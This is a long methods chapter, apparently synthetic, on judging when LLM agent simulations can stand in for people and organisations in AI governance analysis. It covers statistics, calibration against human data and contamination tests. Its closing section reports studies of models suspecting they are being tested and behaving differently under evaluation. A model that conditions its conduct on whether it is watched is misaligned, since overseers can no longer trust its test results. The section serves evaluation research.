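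*The Silicon Society Cookbook* used random draws on a larger scale. Its simulated social networks had seven adjustable features with 1,024 possible combinations, but 595 runs with randomly chosen settings were enough to compare the features, since every run provides information about all seven. The choice of model had the largest influence on how consensus changed, though it explained only 9 per cent of the variance. It also altered the effects of other choices. For example, letting agents see their own survey answers almost stopped the loss of consensus with one model, Qwen, but made no difference with another, Minitaur. Because effects can depend on the model in this way, it is better to test every model with both levels of the fine than to draw the combinations at random.

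**The run as the unit.** Agents in the same run influence one another, so they are not independent observations. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the whole group or interaction sequence as one experimental unit. If *k* runs have *m* agents each, and the outcomes of agents in the same run have a correlation of ρ, the data are worth only

*k* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 30 runs, 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 agents are worth about 59, and an analyst who counted all 3,000 would report margins of error seven times too narrow. The simplest solution is to reduce each run to one number. Starting both versions from the same random seed, as Ye and colleagues did, gives matched pairs and usually a more precise comparison.

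If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. To limit this risk, Ye and colleagues used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of *n* p-values with 0.05/*n*, the next with 0.05/(*n* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, the first passes because it is below 0.0167. The second fails because it is above 0.025, and the third fails because the procedure has already stopped, even though 0.040 is below 0.05.

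Even a result with a fairly small p-value may not hold up. In May, Ye and colleagues reported that showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts increased assortativity (p = 0.014, uncorrected) and that activity levels had no significant effect. In October, using paired and corrected tests, they reported the reverse.

**Choosing a favourable version.** A researcher who tries many versions of a simulation can also publish only the best. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a well-known study of simulated survey respondents with 66 defensible combinations of model, settings and prompt. Among the 53 that produced enough usable answers, the correlation between simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. These respondents did not interact, so the range may differ for simulated societies. Cummins recommends plotting the results of all versions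 side by side, in a specification curve, and testing the chosen version on held-out human data.

### When a conclusion holds in only some models

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds, with one model playing all ten. Opinions ran from −1 to 1 and started with a standard deviation of 0.47. After the discussion, the standard deviation was 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.16 for Claude Opus 5, 0.34 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5. The six models tested ranked in nearly the same order when the topic was a four-day week. Each model had only three to five runs, but the differences are large.

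The researchers also surveyed the agents repeatedly without discussion. The Claude Opus 5 agents' opinions converged as much as they had with discussion, to 0.14, while the GPT-4.1 agents' opinions moved apart, to 0.60. Discussion therefore kept the GPT-4.1 agents' opinions closer together and had almost no effect on the Claude Opus 5 agents. An analyst who used only Claude Opus 5 and skipped the surveys without discussion might conclude that discussion produces consensus.

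A report on such a simulation should give the result for each model, with its exact version, and state in the conclusion which models it applies to, for example "discussion reduced disagreement in GPT-4.1 but not in Claude Opus 5". Averaging across models would hide this difference, as it did for the social network. Nor should the report assume that people would behave as most of the models do. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that models learn from overlapping collections of text and tend to share blind spots. If results differ between models on whether a policy works, the simulation has not answered the question, and officials need to know about the difference.

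### Model updates and what to archive

The two Claude Sonnet versions ended at opposite extremes of the six models, so a ministry that reran its simulation after an upgrade could get a different answer without changing anything else. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that model names containing "latest" point to versions that the provider updates silently. An update can change the model itself, the way it splits text into units, the provider's hidden instructions or the software that runs it, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). Even the number of requests a server processes together can alter rounding and therefore replies. Rerunning a small fixed set of simulations every month would reveal the larger changes.

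Because replies vary, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera do not expect a replication to match the original exactly. They count it as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original mean. This margin can be too loose. If cooperation averaged 80 per cent over 30 runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a replication averaging 72 per cent over another 30 runs would pass, although chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap.

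In addition to the model version, prompts and settings, a replicator needs:

- the date of access and the random seeds
- the complete configuration of each run, including default values
- the unedited reply for every decision
- the log of events and the code that calculated the results
- the model's weights, if they are public

The unedited replies matter because code interprets them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the program counted any reply it could not read after one retry as a defection, so a format that produced more unreadable replies would have appeared to make agents less cooperative. Ye and colleagues recorded which replies were readable, so others can check whether this happened. Saved weights are the only protection against a provider withdrawing a model, which is a strong reason to include at least one open model in any simulation that informs policy.

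### When sensitivity to wording is realistic

People respond to wording too, so a simulation in which wording never mattered would be unrealistic. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes by whether they have a counterpart in human life that human studies or established theory support. For example, a real company may respond differently to a warning in a regulator's letter than to a threat. But a real chief executive doesn't read a bulleted list describing who she is, so a 75-point shift caused by that list is an artefact.

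It is sometimes debatable whether a feature of a simulation is relevant to a claim. Ye and colleagues treat the moral framing of the game as relevant, but treat how often agents are active and how much they remember as irrelevant to their claim about echo chambers. Real people differ in both activity and memory. If the simulated differences are realistic, the changes in assortativity limit where the claim applies instead of casting doubt on it. Since classifying a feature as relevant or irrelevant can determine whether a claim is judged robust, researchers should record the classification before they see the results.

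A change in wording that affects people can also affect agents, but by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. To check for this, the ministry could show two versions of a letter to both compliance officers and its agents. If the milder letter raises reporting by 10 points among the officers and 12 among the agents, the agents' sensitivity is realistic. If it raises reporting by 40 points among the agents, or lowers it, their reaction is an artefact.

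Models can also react too little to changes in wording. Cummins cites an experiment in which researchers made small edits that changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgements, while language models gave the original and edited versions nearly identical ratings. An audit that rewards only stability would count this in the models' favour, so it should include at least one change that people are known to react to.

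## Checking whether agents can stand in for people and organisations

A result that stays the same under every change of wording and model can still be wrong about people, and only a comparison with people can reveal the error. Agents may match people on one measure and fail to match them on others, as in the race game.

Suppose the ministry asks six compliance officers, three from large AI companies and three from small ones, how many of their next ten safety incidents they would report. It puts the same question to six agents with matching personas. It then asks everyone again just after the fine doubles, and once more six months later (for the agents, six simulated months). The figures are invented:

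| | Officers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies, current fine | 10, 9, 5 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Small companies, current fine | 6, 4, 2 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Subgroup difference (large minus small) | 4 | 0 |
| Change in average when the fine doubles | −1 | −3 |
| Change in average over the next six months | +1 | 0 |

The agents' average matches the officers' exactly, but the other measures differ. Two of the officers would report fewer than half of their incidents, but none of the agents would, so the simulation leaves out the companies that an inspector most needs to find. The agents respond to the higher fine in the right direction but three times as strongly as the officers, and they do not reproduce the later recovery.

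Researchers often express an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the spread stays the same after the fine doubles, *d* is 1/2.8 = 0.36 for the officers and 3/0.58 = 5.2 for the agents. The agents' difference in averages is three times too large, but their *d* is 14 times too large because their spread is too low.

Spread also matters when actors react to one another. In the earlier example, ten AI companies imitated each other in publishing safety reports. The number of other companies each one waited for before publishing ranged from zero to nine and averaged four, and all ten eventually published. If every company had waited for exactly four others, none would ever have published, even though the average would have been the same.

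### The average persona

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona", giving a population's typical answers without its variety. They attribute this to training, which rewards a model for predicting common expressions and suppresses rare ones. In one of their examples, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose the numbers in between far less often.

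One review covered 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, chosen from leading AI conferences and highly cited work. Fourteen compared their agents with some human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and seven of those found less variation among agents than among people. Nine of the 21 studies examined questions that depend heavily on diversity, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these nine checked both the average and the spread. Eighteen of the 21 made claims only about qualitative patterns in group behaviour.

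Wu and colleagues would still accept such qualitative claims from a simulation with a realistic average but too little spread, though not exact proportions or the paths of individual agents. They make an exception for claims about tipping points, where researchers should check the spread first. Among the ten companies, for example, removing the variety changed the outcome from all of them publishing to none.

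More randomness in the model's replies doesn't reliably fix low spread. *Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard* tested this on a stylised population of 25 agents whose true mix of strategies was known. At higher randomness settings, the results settled very precisely on the wrong mix. Short personas also cause low spread. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) points out that if a persona gives only age, sex and political position, and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, everyone with that profile must answer a question identically.

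Newer evidence on subgroups is mixed. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared six models with 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories who had rated their life satisfaction. All six models understated the overall variation in ratings, but they ranked income groups in broadly the right order by how much their ratings varied. They also often misjudged how common very low and very high satisfaction were. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. A simulation can therefore understate variety within groups and exaggerate differences between them, which makes the groups look like stereotypes.

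Agents' behaviour over time depends heavily on the opinions they start with. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) isolated one step of an online debate, in which a participant reads other people's messages and revises an opinion. None of the models could reproduce people's initial opinions. When the agents started from opinions they had generated themselves, their revisions differed significantly from human ones. When the researchers gave them people's real opinions instead, they found no significant difference, although this does not prove the revisions were the same. In a longer simulation, agents start each new round from opinions they generated themselves, so errors may build up.

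### How well models predict experiments

The strongest evidence for simulating people with language models comes from predicting how people respond to a treatment. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. In these experiments, randomly chosen groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would, and predicted 469 effects by comparing the simulated answers between groups.

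GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training data cutoff, so memory of the results cannot explain it. In a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

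GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Correlation doesn't measure this error, and would be perfect even if every prediction were exactly double the true effect. A ministry could use such predictions to choose the most promising of ten letters to companies, but not to decide whether the best letter is worth its cost. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

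Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the general case for simulated people. They identify five obstacles:

- too little diversity
- bias
- sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user
- alienness, when human-looking answers come from processes unlike human thought
- poor generalisation to new situations

They think all five problems can be addressed, mainly by adding richer context to prompts and training models further on social science data. They also think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploratory research.

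A test from November 2026 supports them on further training, and shows how far current models still have to go without it. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, took a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and trained it on human data to produce a model called Chiron. Because published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, the researchers took answers written by language models and edited them until the averages, spreads and effects matched the published ones. They then trained the model to give this whole range of answers to the same prompt. The test used 15 other experiments from psychology and management:

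| | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen, before training | Chiron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in Cohen's *d* (25 effects) | 1.25 to 3.90 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is a large effect, so the errors of the three leading models are very large. They arise mostly because the simulated answers varied so little. In one experiment, each of these models had two conditions in which all its simulated participants gave the same answer. The models were much better at predicting the direction of effects than their size. The four models without the extra training, including the original Qwen, got the direction right for 79 to 83 per cent of 42 effects, compared with 90.5 per cent for Chiron.

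These four models also found effects where people had shown none. They correctly produced a null result in only two to five comparisons, while Chiron did so in 14. But Chiron detected only 20 of the effects that were significant in people, while the others detected 29 to 31. False alarms are a more serious problem than missed effects for an analyst who wants to know whether a policy has any effect, because a simulation that nearly always finds an effect cannot identify a policy that has none.

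Chiron's advantage may be smaller on other studies, because the effect-size result rests on eight studies from the same group of journals as the training experiments. Chiron is also still weak at predicting individuals' answers. Given some of a person's records, it predicted about half of that person's other answers correctly, compared with 38 to 42 per cent for the other models. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) likewise reports that "digital twins", agents modelled on particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

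### Why a good fit does not reveal the mechanism

Even perfect predictions would leave open why the agents behave as they do. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, builds an argument on this that goes roughly as follows:

1. Predictive fit shows that a simulation's output matches observed outcomes.
2. The same output can come from recalled training data, from compliance with the prompt, from real interaction between the agents, or from a mixture of these.
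3. Predictive fit therefore does not show which of them produced the output.
4. To replace human subjects, a simulation has to capture the process that produces the human outcome.
5. Predictive fit alone therefore cannot justify replacing human subjects with a simulation.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

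Suppose 14 of 20 simulated companies sign a voluntary safety pledge, and 70 per cent of real companies signed a similar one. The model may have read about the real pledge. The personas may say that each company values its reputation, in which case the agents are following instructions. Or the companies may be reacting to each other's signatures. An analyst can separate these explanations by changing the simulation:

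| Possible source of the 14 signatures | Change to make | What should happen if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled training data | Replace the pledge with one unlike any on record | The number moves away from 14 |
| Compliance with the prompt | Delete the sentence about reputation | Fewer companies sign |
| Interaction | Hide the other companies' decisions | Fewer companies sign |

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) takes this approach. It uses the measured effect of an intervention as evidence, rather than the pattern alone, and checks whether the effect is stable across models and wordings. It also examines the record of each run to see whether the agents acted in the order the proposed mechanism requires. This can establish why the simulated companies signed, but not that real companies signed for the same reason.

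The identification argument is a weak objection to using simulations for forecasting, and the position paper accepts that simulations may generate forecasts. A good forecasting record is useful even if nobody knows what produces it. GPT-4's record of predicting 469 effects is therefore a reason to trust its ranking of the next set of messages to American adults. It is much weaker evidence about a new licensing regime, where forecasts based on recall would fail but forecasts based on interaction between agents might not.

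The evidence needed to support a causal claim depends on whether the claim describes a mechanism or only forecasts an effect. "Reports will fall because companies copy each other" describes a mechanism, and no amount of predictive fit supports it. "Doubling the fine will reduce reports by a tenth" only forecasts an effect, so a record of correctly predicting the effects of similar changes would be enough, though AI governance analysts seldom have one.

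**When the treatment changes the person.** A further problem for causal claims is that a simulated experiment may not be a fair comparison. In a real experiment, participants' backgrounds are fixed before the treatment, but a language model fills in whatever the persona leaves out using the whole prompt, including the treatment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach is technical, the model may start playing a serious athlete. With the other coach, it may play someone less active. A difference in satisfaction could then come from the coaches or from differences between the simulated men.

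In the ministry's simulation, a very high fine might lead the model to imagine a bigger company. Lin and colleagues test for this with a question whose answer the treatment cannot affect, which statisticians call a negative control. The ministry could ask each agent how many employees its company had last year. Suppose 40 per cent of agents say more than 500 at the current fine and 65 per cent at the doubled fine. The distance between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the absolute differences:

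½ × (|0.65 − 0.40| + |0.35 − 0.60|) = 0.25

Random variation alone makes this distance slightly positive, but a distance of 0.25 in a large sample means the ministry is comparing two different groups of companies.

Lin and colleagues found such drift in most of the models they tested, both in opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films. To reduce it, they write the missing details into the persona, identically for both conditions. Details closely related to the question usually reduced the drift, but general ones, such as region, income and education, sometimes increased it in the surveys. The ministry should therefore specify the company's size and past incidents before adding the officer's home town.

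### Two ways of using human data

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways researchers use human data to justify simulated answers. In heuristic validation, they show that agents resemble people in one setting, then use the agents alone in a related one. In statistical calibration, they collect human answers in the setting of interest and use them to correct the simulated ones.

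Heuristic validation is the more common approach and needs the fewest people. It is safe only if two conditions hold. First, the model must not have seen the test cases or related ones in training, since a test on familiar cases overstates how well it will do on unfamiliar ones. Second, replacing human answers with simulated ones must leave the quantity of interest unchanged, which low average error does not guarantee. If agents overstate reporting by five percentage points in large companies and understate it by five in small ones, the overall average can be right while the gap between the groups is ten points off. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which 90 per cent of a model's labels were correct, but a regression using them was biased by about 30 per cent. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

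Researchers can rarely verify the second condition without the human data they hoped to avoid collecting. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider heuristic validation suitable for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis.

Calibration starts from the fact that the error itself can be measured. The researcher collects answers from a modest number of people and has an agent answer for each of them. In its simplest form, the correction is:

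corrected average = average of all simulated answers − (average simulated answer − average human answer in the paired sample)

Suppose the ministry asks 5,000 agents whether they would report a minor incident, and 70 per cent say yes. It also puts the question to 200 real compliance officers, of whom 55 per cent say yes. The agents matched to those 200 officers say yes 68 per cent of the time, so they overstate reporting by 13 points:

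0.70 − (0.68 − 0.55) = 0.57

The result differs from the human 55 per cent because the matched agents said yes slightly less often than the 5,000 did. This suggests that the 200 officers happened to come from companies a little less inclined to report, and the correction allows for that.

The method does not require accurate agents, but it has other assumptions:

- **Same population.** The 200 officers are a random sample of the population that the 5,000 agents represent, or the ministry knows how to reweight them. Volunteers from unusually honest companies would spoil the correction.
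- **Separate data.** Nobody used the officers' answers to train the model or adjust the personas.
- **Same question and conditions.** An error measured at the current fine may not apply at the doubled fine, so the ministry needs a paired sample for each.
- **Enough people.** With 20 officers, the estimate of the error would itself be mostly noise.
- **Independent answers.** The formula suits agents that answer separately. If they influence one another, the paired human data would have to be whole groups of people in the same situation.

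The correction also carries over any errors in the human answers. If officers say they report more incidents than they really do, the corrected figure will reflect that overstatement.

Calibration doesn't always improve precision. The 200 officers alone give a margin of error of about 6.9 points. If the agents give the wrong answer for 23 per cent of the officers, the corrected estimate has a margin of 6.5 points, which is slightly better. If they are wrong about 37 per cent, the margin grows to 8.3 points, and the ministry would have done better to ignore the agents. A more flexible version avoids this by choosing how much weight to give them:

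estimate = human average − λ × (average of the paired simulated answers − average of all simulated answers)

The estimate equals the human average when λ = 0 and, if the two sets of agents are separate, the simple correction when λ = 1. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the margin smallest, so in large samples using the agents cannot make the estimate less precise. At λ = 0.5, the ministry's estimate would be 0.55 − 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.70) = 0.56.

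The gains so far are small. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions would have, a gain of about 13 per cent. In another, on social surveys, the gain was at most 14 per cent. Better models could raise these figures, but only so far, because people's answers are partly unpredictable. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers choose a correction and divide a budget between human and simulated answers. For a ministry that can survey 200 officers, the simplest choice may be to spend the whole budget on surveying more officers.

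### Laboratories, ministries and states

Compliance officers are numerous enough to survey, but the actors that matter most in AI governance simulations are often the leaders of a few AI laboratories, a ministry or a state. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers propose language models precisely for studying elites and other people who are hard to reach. But the same difficulty makes the simulation hard to check. Suppose a ministry wants to simulate a race between five laboratories. If all five would answer its questions honestly, it doesn't need agents. If only one will answer, the ministry can check the simulation against only that laboratory, and it can't tell whether a mismatch reflects a systematic error or a peculiarity of that laboratory.

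Organisations also decide collectively, so a single persona may be the wrong unit. Suppose three directors of a laboratory must choose between a full release, a limited release and a delay:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Full | Limited | Delay |
| Director B | Limited | Delay | Full |
| Director C | Delay | Full | Limited |

When the directors of an AI laboratory compare two options at a time, a majority may prefer a full release to a limited one, a limited release to a delay, and a delay to a full release. No single agent with consistent preferences can represent such a board. If the directors vote first between full and limited release and then compare the winner with a delay, they delay. If they vote first between limited release and delay and then compare the winner with a full release, they release in full. Whoever sets the order of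 the votes therefore decides the outcome, but a persona prompt such as "you are the leadership of an AI laboratory" doesn't specify that order.

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text, so an agent that talks like a minister may not decide like one. It adds that institutions determine which options people have, what they know and what happens if they break a rule. A simulated ministry therefore needs its legal powers, budget, deadlines and approval procedure as well as a convincing minister. An analyst can check the institutional details against statutes and organisation charts, even if nobody will disclose what the minister thinks.

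Three sources of human evidence could fill part of the gap on questions such as whether a laboratory would delay a release after a failed safety test if a rival was about to launch.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert role-players | They face exactly the same untried situation as the agents, and can decide as a group | They are stand-ins too, without the real money, careers or loyalties |
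| Archival decisions | Real organisations made them under real pressure | Cases are few, records are incomplete, and the model may have read them |
| Structured elicitation | People who know the organisation can give probabilities for the exact question | They predict a decision instead of making one |

Role-players are the best source of evidence on how a group reaches a decision. Former laboratory staff could play the board while agents play a second board with the same documents. The analyst could then compare which options each group considered, who objected and what changed participants' minds. A few sessions can show that the agents overlook an option every human group discussed, but they cannot establish how often real boards would choose it.

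Archives are the only one of the three sources with real decisions, but a small archive is a weak test. If the analyst finds eight comparable yes-or-no decisions, an agent that guesses at random with equal odds has a 14 per cent chance of getting at least six right. The records may also be unrepresentative, because delays that a laboratory never announced are missing from public records. Archives work much better for routine decisions. A regulator that publishes 300 enforcement decisions a year provides enough cases for calibration and held-out tests, although its response to an unprecedented crisis remains unknown.

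In structured elicitation, the analyst asks each expert separately for a probability and their reasons, lets the experts read one another's reasons, and then asks them to revise. The experts should do this before they see the simulation, which might influence them. Suppose 12 former employees and officials put the chance of a delay between 20 and 50 per cent, while the agents delay in 95 of 100 runs. Either the experts or the agents are badly wrong, and the analyst should not use the simulation until she knows which. If the agents delay in 35 runs, they agree with the experts, but the analyst could have got that estimate from the experts alone.

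Simulation can still help to work out what follows when several such decisions interact. The analyst can test whether the uncertainty about the laboratory matters by replacing its agent with a coded rule that delays 20 per cent of the time, then 35, then 50. If the proposed policy works at all three rates, the decision does not depend on knowing exactly how often the laboratory would delay. If it works only at 50 per cent, the ministry needs to know before it acts that the recommendation depends on a rate nobody has measured.

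## Models that recognise the experiment, and agents that represent AI systems

Agents may closely match people's behaviour only because the model was trained on accounts of it. Training data include histories of wars, descriptions of classic experiments and essays on why AI companies would race. If the data also include the result that a simulation is supposed to produce independently, the simulation is contaminated. Suppose agents playing American leaders in October 1962 respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade, as Kennedy did. The agents may have weighed the options, or the model may be repeating one of many accounts of the crisis. The difference matters if an analyst treats the blockade as evidence that the same agents would handle a new crisis, such as a dispute over AI chips, as real leaders would.

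### A dispute over a naming game

The best-known argument about contamination concerns the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and score points if they pick the same name. Whole populations of agents settled on one name without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the rules and asked which theory the rules resembled, what to do after a match and how play would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating the matching name, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may simply have been reproducing published research.

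Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who built the simulation, disagree. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, they point out that a model can recognise a game without recalling its outcome. When they questioned the models further, every model's answers assumed a single partner, not a population. If all agents had stuck to the first name that matched a partner's, as the models advised, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed. The researchers accept that contamination may be a bigger problem in games with a famous human result.

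Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, later found another explanation for some of the agreement. In a similar game, every agent saw the same ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of eight models still converged every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Some of the speed had therefore come from the shared order, not from negotiation or from research the model had read.

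### Four tests for contamination

The table applies four tests to the simulated missile crisis.

| Test | Application to the 1962 crisis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to name the case | Show it the prompt in a separate session and ask which event this is | A model may recognise the crisis without relying on what it knows |
| Disguise names and dates | Use two invented countries, an invented island and the year 2031 | The structure of the story may still give it away |
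| Alter the payoffs | Have the missiles arrive by air, so that a blockade stops nothing | An agent may fail because it misunderstands the situation |
| Use events after the training cutoff | Simulate a crisis that happened after the model's training data end | Suitable events are few |

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the effect of disguising an experiment by giving three open models a scripted version of Solomon Asch's conformity study, with and without its name in the prompt. In the original study, several people working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the models almost never conformed. When it did, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3 per cent of the time, often stating the right answer before overriding it, while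 the two Llama models still almost never conformed. An analyst using gpt-oss-120B could have found almost no conformity or more than twice the human rate, depending on whether the prompt named the experiment. Bose cautions that the name may have worked as an instruction rather than a reminder.

Replacing the lines with invented symbols helps to detect whether a model is recalling the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and gave the model a persona that valued group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2 per cent of the time on the lines but 3.8 per cent on the symbols. This difference is consistent with the model having memorised the specific experiment.

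Altering the payoffs is a stronger test because it makes the remembered answer wrong. Bin Tareaf used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40. Offers of 33 and 37 show whether the responder is following the human habit or the payoffs, because the habit leads it to accept them and the payoffs lead it to reject them.

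Of the 12 open models tested, only the one trained for reasoning started accepting offers at 40 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which looks like recall of the human result. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, which looks more like a failure to understand the game. These models are small by current standards, and leading models may do better. For AI races, the version of the race game with no risk of a setback serves the same purpose.

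If a simulation is tested on events after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have learned the outcome in training, but it may still have learned general theories that the agents then act out. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a known experiment is enough and suggest inventing a new game, although researchers would then need new human data for comparison. Researchers could also use a model trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data cannot include later experiments, but such a model would be of little use for playing an AI company because its training data doesn't cover AI companies either.

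### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) measured how common it is for models to recognise the experiment. It audited 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against the six principles that PIMMUR stands for. Its percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
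| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to a summary written by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep a record of earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot infer the purpose of the experiment from its instructions | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

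Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six criteria. To test unawareness, the researchers showed the studies' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly 65.2 per cent of the time. Recognition was most common for strategic games, the category that includes AI races, where only 17.3 per cent of studies passed. In an earlier pilot, older models answered correctly 50.8 per cent of the time. The researchers infer that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the difference may come from the choice of studies.

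They then reproduced five published simulations with the principles enforced:

- **Fake news.** The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that sentence, the share who believed the news fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent.
- **Telephone game.** The original agents had orders to pass on a message as accurately as possible. Without them, the message changed faster.
- **Herd effect.** Agents followed the majority less often when they had to learn others' views through discussion instead of reading a count.
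- **Social balance.** This theory holds that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The share of balanced trios fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent when agents had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom.
- **Network growth.** A few agents still collected most of the friends, as in the original.

The paper reports that such findings often vanish or reverse, but in its own results four effects weakened and one remained intact. The first two results also show the influence of instructions, not of agents recognising the experiment. In the social balance study, the new design hid other information along with the experiment's purpose, so agents may have misjudged the relationships. The original result was already weak, because a trio counts as balanced unless exactly two of its three pairs are friends, and tossing a coin for each pair would produce balance 62.5 per cent of the time.

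The audit is still an easy check to run. Before simulating higher fines, the ministry can show its prompts to the model in a separate session and ask what the study is about. If the model answers "whether fines make companies hide incidents", the ministry should rewrite the prompts or test how much recognising the study's purpose changes the result.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also infer that it is being tested, even if it has never been given a description of the experiment. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records in each group of conventional tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Unprompted, it mentioned the possibility of a test much less often, in 1.2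 to 26.8 per cent of tests of its conduct and 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

Telling a model that the situation is real does not stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told they were dealing with real users still put the probability of a test at 15 to 55 per cent. Asking models whether they suspect a test is also unreliable. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), models took the question itself as a sign of a test, so their answers do not show what they had assumed before being asked.

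Some developers instead measure how often a model's output mentions that it might be in a test, and compare the rate in tests with the rate in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a high rate in tests as a sign that the scenarios are contrived. Beam's rate in safety tests was close to the normal rate in real use, except in tests where users tried to persuade it to abandon its safety rules. This comparison misses any suspicion that doesn't appear in the output.

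*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Researchers can fix an unrealistic environment, for example by replacing placeholder file names, but they can do little about a task that nobody would give a model in real life. A model asked to command a nuclear arsenal has good reason to suspect a test, and many AI governance simulations involve such tasks.

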